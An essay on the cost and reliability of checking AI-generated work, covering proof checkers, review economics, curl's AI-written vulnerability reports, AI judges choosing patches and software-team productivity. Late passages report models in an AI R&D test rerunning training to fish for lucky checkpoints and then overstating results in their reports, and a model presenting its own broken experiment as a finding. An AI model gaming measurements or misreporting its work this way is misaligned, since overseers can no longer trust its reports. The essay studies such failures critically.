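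Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why. The determinant of a map like this could contain up to 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers it very unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. The answer was easy to confirm, but random guessing, even on a huge scale, was not enough to produce it. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

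Readers could check the counterexample without trusting the model or Alpöge. *Jacobian conjecture solution* confirms it with short Mathematica code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others used Lean to check it on the day of the announcement.

### What a proof checker guarantees

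Most theorems can't be confirmed by such a short calculation. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to assign "true" or "false" to each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, any method's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

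The model found a method whose running time grows roughly like *e* to the power *n*/√(log *n*). Since √(log *n*) increases without limit, this eventually grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every positive *c*. Running the method on examples can't establish that, because the claim covers lists of every length, so a person or a machine has to check the whole argument.

OpenAI released a Lean proof with the result, so a computer could check it. Within a week, *Computational Complexity* (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, discussed what the refutation meant for other well-known problems.

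To use a proof checker, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small central program, the *kernel*, checks whether each step follows from the accepted rules and rejects the proof if any step does not, however convincing it looks to a human reader. The false-pass rate in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, so a pass remains reliable even if only one candidate in a million is right.

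The kernel could contain a bug, but Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that this is very unlikely to matter, because specialists have put hundreds of years of combined work into such systems. A false theorem would get through only if the mistake in its proof happened to trigger the bug. Checking a result with two separately built systems, as happened with the Jacobian counterexample, reduces the risk further.

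It is much more likely that someone proves the wrong statement. Cook came across an example while working for Amazon's drone programme. Developers had formally verified collision-avoidance software, but the proof assumed that two aircraft fly at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The proof was valid, but it had little bearing on real aircraft, which don't fly like that.

The same thing can happen in pure mathematics. If the formal definition of running time left out some of the steps a method takes, a slow method could count as fast, and a proof checker would accept a proof that appeared to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but did not. A person who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. They can skip the proof itself, which is usually far longer.

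How much a user has to read over many attempts depends on who writes the theorem statement. If a person writes one statement in advance, it needs only one careful reading, however many candidate proofs there are. If the agent writes a new statement each time, somebody has to read every statement whose proof passes, and an agent that can't prove the intended theorem may end up proving an easier one.

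## What it costs when people do the checking

A compiler or a proof checker can reject a thousand candidates overnight. Much other work has no such automatic check, so a person has to examine each candidate, and the cost of their time limits how many attempts are worth making.

### The review-share threshold

As in the first section, let *a* be the price of an attempt, *c* the price of a check (here a person's review) and *p* the success rate. Let *N* be the average number of attempts a user needs to get a right answer. The user always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it is wrong, and the user is back at the start with *N* attempts still to go on average. So

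*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*

which gives *N* = 1/*p*. Each attempt costs *a* + *c*, so a right answer costs (*a* + *c*) / *p* on average.

If the same job costs *h* by hand, the agent is cheaper only when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / *h*

If computing is free, *a* is zero and the right-hand side becomes *c*/*h*, the review share. If reviewing a candidate takes 20% as long as doing the job, the agent must succeed more than 20% of the time, even though its attempts are free. The threshold is the same for a user who lets the agent try once and does the job by hand if it fails, because the review costs *c* and has a chance *p* of saving *h*.

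In the running example, the review share is 20%, but the agent succeeds only 10% of the time. Reviewing every candidate therefore costs about twice as much per right answer as doing the job by hand, which costs $500.

The formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, and that the user knows this chance. The user usually knows only an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours (close to its time horizon), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

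Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on each task where its results are mixed. Its first attempt then succeeds on 50% of the tasks. But it can never do two-thirds of the remaining tasks, so the second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time and the third only 10%. With a review share of 20%, the first attempt is worth reviewing and the second is not, even if computing is free.

### Screening candidates before review

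An imperfect automatic test can make a low success rate affordable. In the running example, reviewing only the candidates that pass the test cuts the average number of reviews per right answer from ten to about 1.5. The cost of a right answer then falls from $1,020 to about $168, including $147 for reviews. If computing is free, the chance that a passing candidate is right, 68%, now has to exceed the review share, and it easily does.

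This calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and takes the same time to review each candidate. But in METR's study of pull requests, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If the reviewer in the example randomly rejected 32% of correct candidates, the cost of each correct answer would rise from $168 to about $248.

Missing a wrong candidate can be much more expensive. Suppose the reviewer accepts every right candidate and one in five of the wrong ones that passed the test. About 9% of the accepted candidates are wrong. If each wrong one does $5,000 of damage, the expected damage is about $430 per accepted candidate, and the total cost per accepted candidate is nearly $590. Doing the job by hand for $500 would have been cheaper, assuming the person makes no mistakes.

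The miss rate of one in five is made up, but it may not be too high, because the wrong candidates that pass a test tend to be the hardest to spot.

### A cost model for long tasks

A cost model posted on an online forum in February 2026 applies the same arithmetic to longer tasks, on which agents succeed less often. It includes two ways to calculate the success rate, both based on METR's data.

The first comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail at every stage of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

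*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that the failure rate may decline, so that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next hour. His formula can be written as

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is the same as Ord's formula. A smaller *κ* means that the failure rate declines faster. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models of the time and about 0.37 for people. Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right, though the two formulas fit the data about equally well. Their results diverge on long tasks. For an agent with a five-hour horizon and a 40-hour task, Ord's formula gives an average of 256 attempts per success, while Hamilton's gives about 20 if *κ* is 0.7.

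In the forum post's example, a task takes a person 40 hours at $150 an hour, so doing it by hand costs $6,000. The agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a step, so one attempt costs 40 × 80 × $0.22 = $704. With a review share of 20%, each review takes eight hours and costs $1,200. Since (40/5)^0.7 is about 4.29, the success rate is 0.5^4.29, or 5.1%, and the user needs 19.5 attempts on average. The total is about $37,200, roughly six times the cost of doing the job by hand. Reviews account for about $23,400 of this, so using the agent would still cost far more than doing the job by hand even if computing were free.

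### The same task with a current time horizon

The five-hour horizon is out of date. It matches that of Claude Opus 4.5, which was the longest METR had measured as of January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

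If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the agent needs an average of two attempts at the 40-hour task, and the total falls to about $3,800. Ord's and Hamilton's formulas agree at this length because both give a 50% success rate at the horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human working times could make METR's horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The table shows the cost of the 40-hour task across that range, with *κ* at 0.7 and the post's other assumptions unchanged.

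| Time horizon | Success rate | Average attempts | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (the post's figure) | 5% | 19.5 | $37,200 |
| 17 hours | 29% | 3.5 | $6,600 |
| 40 hours (the current estimate) | 50% | 2 | $3,800 |
| 92 hours | 68% | 1.5 | $2,800 |

At $6,000 by hand, the agent is cheaper in the last two rows and slightly more expensive in the second.

Under the model's assumptions, an agent breaks even on tasks about 2.1 times as long as its horizon. Even free computing would raise this to only 3.3 times. For a 40-hour horizon, the break-even length would rise from about two weeks of work to a little over three. Doubling the horizon would double both lengths.

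But METR measures horizons mostly on tasks that a program can grade, while the cost model covers work that a person has to review. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about one-sixth as long when maintainers graded its work as when tests did. If the same ratio held for today's models, the 40-hour task would cost about $21,600.

The difference may be even larger for work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. So the recalculation shows that agents have become much cheaper on well-defined tasks, but not that a week of ordinary professional work is now worth delegating.

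### Is review most of the cost?

The forum post also claims that review makes up 45–70% of the total cost under plausible assumptions. In its model, every attempt gets one review, so this percentage depends only on the costs of review and computing per hour of human work, not on the success rate or task length. Under the main assumptions, these costs are $30 and $17.60, so review is 63% of the total.

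The post mistakenly puts review at 52% of the total if a step costs 10 cents instead of 22. Cheaper computing can only increase review's share. At 10 cents a step, computing costs $8 per hour of human work, so review is 79% of the total.

The range is also too narrow. The post allows for steps that cost 2 to 55 cents, 50 to 120 steps an hour, wages of $100 to $200 an hour, and a person reviewing for 10% to 30% of each hour. Combining the extremes puts review at 13% to 98% of the total cost.

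Real projects vary almost as much. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, the agent that rebuilt *gotree* used about 40 cents to $3 of computing for each hour of human work. Translating Bun cost about $27 an hour, assuming three engineers work a combined 6,000 hours a year. At $30 an hour, review would make up about 52% of the total at Bun's price and 91–99% at *gotree*'s. This supports the post's general point that review usually costs more than computing, though both projects relied on automatic tests and needed far less human review than the model assumes.

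### Cheaper ways to review

The formula assumes every review costs the same, but people can often reject bad work at a glance. Suppose that in the running example, confirming a correct candidate costs $100 but rejecting a wrong one costs only $10. A correct answer then costs $210, made up of $20 for the attempts, $90 for nine rejections and $100 for the final review. If computing were free, the agent would cost less than the $500 job at any success rate above 2.4%, instead of 20%.

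How often quick rejection works depends on how convincing the wrong candidates are. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he writes that curl's maintainers quickly dismiss most reports of possible security flaws, although an assessment can take from hours to several days and usually involves several people. By October 2026, he noted in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take longer to assess. As models improve, quick rejection may therefore save less time on each wrong candidate, though there should also be fewer of them.

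Failed attempts can also be useful. METR roughly estimated in 2025 that making an agent's pull request mergeable takes a little over half as long as doing the whole task. Suppose repairing a rejected candidate in the running example costs $270 instead of $500. Even with a success rate of 10%, a user who makes one attempt, reviews it and repairs it if necessary pays about $345 on average, which is less than doing the job by hand. The saving depends on the reviewer finding what is wrong.

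For long tasks, a user can check the work in stages. The forum post's original agent has a five-hour horizon, so the user could divide the 40-hour task into eight five-hour stages. The agent succeeds on half of its attempts at each stage, so each stage takes two attempts on average, and the total cost falls from $37,200 to about $3,800. Doing the job by hand costs $6,000, so the user could spend about $2,200, or nearly 15 hours of paid work, on planning the stages and joining the results before working by hand became cheaper. This works only if a reviewer can judge each stage before the later ones exist, which is harder when an early design decision looks sensible and causes trouble only at the end.

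Sampling can save even more when the agent produces many separate results. Suppose it fills in 1,000 customer records, and a person checks 100 at random and finds no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the error rate is then probably below 3%, so the other 900 records contain at most about 27 errors. Checking them all at $100 each would cost $90,000. If each error does $1,000 of damage, using the records unchecked is cheaper, since the expected damage is at most about $27,000. At $5,000 per error, the damage could reach $135,000, which is more than checking would cost.

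Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how common errors are, but not to tell which of the unchecked records contain them, so sampling won't let them pick the right patch out of a batch of 100. Having another AI system do the review could help, and the next section examines how well that works.

### When other people pay for the review

In the examples so far, the same user has paid for both the attempts and the reviews. When code waits for a company's own staff to review it, the company can at least weigh one cost against the other, as a later section discusses. The incentives are worse when outsiders make the attempts and someone else has to check them.

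Suppose a project pays a $1,000 reward for each real security flaw, and an outsider's agent writes reports for $2 each, 1% of which are correct. For 100 reports, the outsider spends $200 and earns $1,000. If each review costs $100, the project spends $10,000 on reviews plus the $1,000 reward. The outsider has no reason to stop, because the project pays for the reviews.

In 2025, curl, which used to pay such rewards, received many AI-written reports that looked like detailed research but described flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). At that rate, the maintainers had to assess more than 20 reports for each vulnerability they confirmed.

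Stenberg first tried to change the reporters' behaviour. According to the news site LWN, he made them declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that worthless AI reports had stopped being a problem and that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again. Almost all reporters now used AI, but most of their reports were very good. The maintainers assessed six or seven reports for each confirmed vulnerability instead of 20. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, so the total workload was larger than ever.

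By May the number of reports had grown further, to more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, whom Willison quotes. In July the maintainers took a month off and accepted no security reports. In October they received about ten a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24.

Some people advised him to ignore what they called AI slop. He replied in *ignore the slop* that the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would leave curl's users exposed. Throwing reports away unread becomes harder to justify as more of them turn out to be right.

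Since October 26, curl has instead asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this won't reduce the work per report and will give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He calls the change part of a survival strategy.

The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, because it was receiving more AI-assisted changes of varying quality. The preprint server arXiv capped submissions in the same month. Such limits directly restrict the number of attempts, since the work of reviewing them falls on people other than the submitters. They also hold back contributors whose work is good. Removing the reward had already reduced the incentive to submit weak reports, and curl's disclosure policy still rules out paying for reports.

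A batch of reports from November shows how much the success rate depends on what counts as a success. The maintainers had signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, and on November 5 it sent them 45 reports at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

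The success rate was 11% counting only vulnerabilities, or nine assessments for each one, and 91% counting every real problem. Both figures matter to the maintainers, because an ordinary bug is still worth knowing about but is rarely as urgent as a security flaw. Many of these bugs were so unlikely to occur that no user had reported them. Some reports came with a patch that was almost right, but more often the maintainers had to read an overlong report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme if its findings remained so trivial.

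## Whether AI can do the checking

AI makes attempts cheap, and it may be able to make checking cheap too. In the running example, a person's review costs $100, while a second AI system can read the same candidate for a few cents. If that system never made mistakes, a right answer would cost a little over $20 instead of $1,020. Some programmers already use AI to help with code review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes having coding agents sort incoming pull requests, and cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent.

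Even an imperfect checker leaves a person with fewer candidates to read if it throws out most of the wrong ones, and better models should be better at checking too. Many researchers assume that checking is easier than producing, so that a model can recognise a right answer it would rarely have found, but this isn't true of everything. For example, a model that never learned a date can't confirm it by reading it again. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study in which checking gave the open model Qwen-2 no advantage on a set of factual questions. In the paper's own experiments with invented facts, checking did give an advantage, but only for a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

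### Choosing among eight patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested AI checking on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, made eight independent attempts at each task and then judged its own patches in two ways.

A *critic* reads the description of the fault and one patch, and votes on whether the patch fixes it. Each patch received five votes, and the system dropped any patch with no votes in its favour. A *comparator* reads two patches, states what is probably wrong with the program, lists what each patch changes, and picks one or declares a tie. It judged every pair in both orders, and a patch won only if it was picked both times. The system chose the patch with the most wins as its answer. Neither the critic nor the comparator ran the code or saw the benchmark's tests.

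| Method of choosing a patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (a separate single attempt) | 67.0% |
| Random pick from the eight | 68.4% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 70.0% |
| Comparators only, knockout tournament | 74.6% |
| Comparators only, every pair | 75.8% |
| Critics, then comparators | 76.4% |
| Perfect selection | 79.0% |

The judges gained 9.4 of the 12 points available over the single attempt, or 78%. That share was about 75% when measured from a random pick. The critics contributed little. Requiring all five votes instead of one lowered the result to 76.0% because it rejected some correct patches.

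Judging, with three comparisons of each pair, cost about 20 cents per task, compared with 90 cents for the eight attempts. On 105 of the 118 tasks that the system still failed, the batch contained no correct patch, so a better judge couldn't have helped. Doubling the batch to 16 attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch only to 79.2%.

This brought a small model up to the level of a larger one at about the same price. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.4% on its own for $1.05 per task, while GPT-5.4 nano with three comparisons of each pair scores 76.2% for $1.10. The comparison is loose because the two systems ran under different settings.

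The judges did worse on patches from other models. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, comparators gained only 27% of what perfect selection would have added, and choosing the shortest patch would have solved more tasks (62.8% instead of 61.0%). But for one of the Qwen models, the shortest patch was right only 29.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a random one. A user without the answers couldn't have known which method to trust.

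### Knowing when every candidate is wrong

A comparator can find the best patch in a batch without showing that it is right. The system above always returns a patch, even if all eight are wrong, so on 118 of the 500 tasks the user would receive a wrong patch with no warning. If a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system's 76.4% success rate is below the 80% needed to break even. The true rate is probably lower still, because the benchmark's own tests pass some wrong patches.

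To do better, an AI must be able to reject a whole batch, which is the critic's job. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often several critics made mistakes. The table below applies those error rates to the running example, where one candidate in ten is right and a person reviews whatever the critic accepts. It leaves out the cost of running the critic.

| Candidates | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Reliability of a pass | Cost per right answer |
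|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 94% | 31% | 25% | $418 |
| School mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 96% | 35% | 23% | $449 |
| Competition programs (LiveCodeBench) | 97% | 56% | 16% | $640 |
| Patches (SWE-bench Verified) | 94% | 96% | 10% | $1,040 |

Without a critic, using the agent costs $1,020, compared with $500 for doing the job by hand. The mathematics critics would make the agent worth using, even though about three-quarters of what they accept is wrong. The patch critic would be worse than having no critic, because it accepted 96% of the wrong patches, although it rejected only 6% of the right ones.

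Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the mathematics critic had only 1.7 billion parameters and the patch critic had 27 billion. A mathematical solution usually contains every step a reader needs, whereas the effect of a patch depends on code elsewhere in the program. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the patch critic access to the rest of the project, it picked the right patch 63% of the time, ignoring ties, up from 56%. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same candidates.

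These critics were small models, and they read shortened versions of long patches, so the best current models would probably do better. AI reviewers also differ in which mistakes they make. The AI filter in Iyengar's example rejected so many correct patches that the agent's score fell by seven points. Of the 45 reports Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, only four were false alarms, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed. False alarms are much easier to count than misses, because the maintainers read every report, while somebody would have to find the missed flaws another way.

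### Repeating and combining weak checks

Repetition can make a weak judge reliable if its mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 15 independent comparisons, each right 63% of the time, would be right about 85% of the time. Real judges gain much less, because a judge that misreads a patch once will mostly misread it the same way again. GPT-5.4 nano solved 75.5% of the tasks with one comparison per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen, although judging with fifteen cost almost five times as much as with three.

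Comparing candidates with each other can work better than scoring them one at a time. On the GSM-Plus math benchmark, a critic that scored candidates separately had a tie for the top score on 56% of the problems with two candidates and 93% with eight. With eight candidates, choosing by the critic's score solved 62.8% of the problems, less than the 66.9% solved by a simple majority vote. Comparing candidates in pairs solved 75.5%. At least one candidate was correct on 83.6% of the problems, which is the most that any method of choosing among them could solve.

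Combining different checks is another option, but a plain majority vote can be less accurate than the best check alone. Suppose one check is right 80% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time, all independently. A majority vote among the three is right only 70% of the time, because the two weak checks often outvote the good one. Giving the good check more weight avoids this, but somebody first has to find out which check is the good one.

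*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents a method called Weaver, which weights each check by its estimated accuracy. On college-level questions answered by a model with 8 billion parameters, a single attempt was right about 64% of the time. Curves fitted to the results level off at these values as the number of attempts grows:

- 74% for majority voting
- 81% for a naive combination of the checks
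- 85% for Weaver
- 99% for coverage

Weaver gets about 60% of the possible improvement, roughly twice as much as voting does. These values are extrapolations, and because the questions are multiple-choice, some of the coverage comes from lucky guesses that no check should be expected to recognise.

A stronger judge is not always worth the extra cost. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), both weak and strong AI judges rejected fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had produced them. For that model's answers, checking improved accuracy by at most about ten percentage points, and the strong judge did little better than the weak one. Larger judges were not much better on very hard problems either. Iyengar similarly found that a fixed test suite misses more of a strong model's mistakes, but here even using a better check didn't make up the difference.

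### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the accounts of people who haven't logged in for a year. The agent writes a program that also deletes accounts created yesterday, because their owners have never logged in. If a second copy of the same model reviews the program, it may interpret the request the same way and approve it. The second copy hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, so that reasoning can't mislead it, but both copies learned from the same data and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

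Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors, so Catalini and his co-authors were right to warn about shared blind spots. But a second model still catches some mistakes that the first one misses, and a model from another company may have different blind spots.

AI judges may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased.

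When GPT-5.4 nano chose among its own eight patches, a general preference for its own work wouldn't have changed the ranking, because it would have favoured all of them equally. This bias does more harm when a model has to decide whether its best candidate is good enough, or whether to replace a person's work with its own. Similarly, comparing the eight patches won't reveal a misunderstanding that affects all of them.

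### Checks that run something

A judge that only reads a candidate can rely only on the request, the candidate and its training. Running the candidate adds information that the judge might not have been able to work out. If a suitable check already exists, AI judges may add nothing. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order, a simple program can follow a plan to check whether it works. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the first plan was right 59.5% of the time. With five plans to choose from, the AI judges and the simple program both reached 99.0%, but the judges' system used six times as much text. Stopping at the first plan that worked would have cut the text used by another two-thirds.

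The same comparison on other tasks gave similar results:

- On competition programming problems, the AI judges and the problems' public tests both raised the success rate from 70.2% to 75.2%.
- On hard formal proofs, AI judges that couldn't use Lean raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%, which could be chance. Running Lean on every proof would have reached 32.3%, the full coverage of the batch.
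- In CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence using certain concepts, AI comparators lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. Their preferences didn't match what the task required, possibly because they favoured sentences that read well.

But a check on finished work may not help with unfinished work. Anyone can quickly confirm that a completed sudoku is right, but it can be hard to tell whether a half-filled one still has a solution. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that for some problems with an easy final check, judging the next step is as hard as solving the problem. If a user divides a long task into stages, an AI that can check the final result may not be able to check each stage.

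If no test exists, an AI can write one. A test needs an input and the right output for it. An AI can produce thousands of inputs for almost nothing, but it may get the outputs wrong if it has misunderstood the request. Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests, which caught at most a quarter of the hidden faults, and fewer when the model had already seen the faulty program.

Running several candidates on the same inputs and comparing their outputs can expose errors without anyone guessing the right output. Suppose a shop wants a discount on large orders, and three candidate programs agree on every order except one of exactly $100, where two give the discount and one doesn't. At least one program must be wrong, and a person can find out which by deciding whether a $100 order should get the discount, without reading the three programs. The method misses any mistake that all three programs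 make.

Running a candidate is also less informative if the result depends partly on chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training AI. The goal was to match the improvement from a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved about 15% of that improvement and Fable none.

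Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good. In its working notes, Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

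This is the same problem of many attempts producing false passes, but here the check is a noisy measurement. If a score varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Running the winning method again would remove this advantage, because the new run wasn't selected for its high score. A second AI could do that with some extra computing, but only if it can run the experiment itself. If it only reads the first model's report, it can't discover runs that the report leaves out.

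Formal proofs are the best case for AI checking, because one AI can write a program and another can try to prove that it meets its specification. A proof checker then makes sure the proof has no mistakes. The remaining risk is that the specification doesn't describe what the user wants.

### When the request is unclear

In the shop example, the programs' disagreement showed that the request was incomplete. Running more inputs or adding more judges could not determine whether an order of exactly $100 should get the discount, because that depends on what the shop's owner wants. AI can help by finding such questions, but if it also answers them, it may only be confirming its own assumptions.

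Professional work often involves many such questions. In an October round of tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

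In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A check that the experiment had finished would have passed, because the program ran and produced data. A reviewer had to ask whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to. Another AI might well have noticed the problem, since an empty answer is easy to spot, but it would have had to question the set-up as well as the calculations.

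Other faults were matters of taste. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the result was cluttered. The criteria for an AI judge could include "don't include too much information", but the judge would still have to decide how much is too much. Hand grading also revealed differences that didn't show up in benchmark results. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

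According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a staff member had submitted it, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work is ready to use. But Hong and colleagues removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work.

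## How checking limits productivity in software teams

An agent can write code in minutes, but somebody still has to check it, and developers spend much of the week on other work. A team's productivity can therefore rise far less than the speed at which it writes code.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed a rule in 1967 for machines with several processors, and it applies to any job made up of parts. If one part takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

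1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 8 checking it, and 20 on other work such as planning, meetings and finding out what customers want. Writing takes 30% of the week, the middle of the 25–35% range that Dubach (2026) gives for software development. The table shows how long the same work takes after an agent makes the writing ten times faster.

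| Change | Writing | Checking | Other work | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 8 | 20 | 40 | – |
| Writing ten times faster | 1.2 | 8 | 20 | 29.2 | 1.37-fold |
| The same, but checking takes half as long again | 1.2 | 12 | 20 | 33.2 | 1.20-fold |
| The same, but checking is twice as fast | 1.2 | 4 | 20 | 25.2 | 1.59-fold |
| The same, but checking is ten times faster | 1.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 22 | 1.82-fold |

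Once writing takes 1.2 hours, a faster agent can save at most that much, while halving the 8 hours of checking would save four. If checking grew to 18.8 hours because the agent's code was harder to follow or contained more mistakes, the team would lose all the time it had saved on writing.

Checking takes up more of the week even when each change is no harder to check than before. A developer who uses the freed time to do 1.37 times as much work spends about 11 hours a week on checking instead of 8.

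The law assumes that people can move from writing to checking as needed, but many teams leave reviews to the few senior engineers who know the code best. If these engineers can review 50 changes a week, and the rest of the team goes from writing 50 a week to 100, the team still merges 50 and the queue grows by 50 every week. The team can merge more only if it finds more reviewers, speeds up reviews or merges some changes without review.

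### METR's 2025 trial

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the speed of real programming work (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

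Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with equal odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use other tools or none. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

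Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

Checking was part of the problem. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. One spent at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and doing the task by hand. In the screen recordings METR analysed, when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

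That 9% accounts for only part of the slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, including about 11 spent reviewing and cleaning up. Without that work, it would still take about 108. The developers also spent time writing instructions for the AI and waiting for it, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

The developers knew their projects unusually well, so they had little to learn from the AI. It slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar ones it could help a lot. For example, a developer who had never used one feature of the version-control program Git thought AI had saved three hours. In earlier trials with simpler set tasks, developers worked 21% or 56% faster with AI, depending on the trial. Becker and colleagues don't claim their result holds for most developers, and it is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

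### Why the follow-up couldn't give a reliable answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

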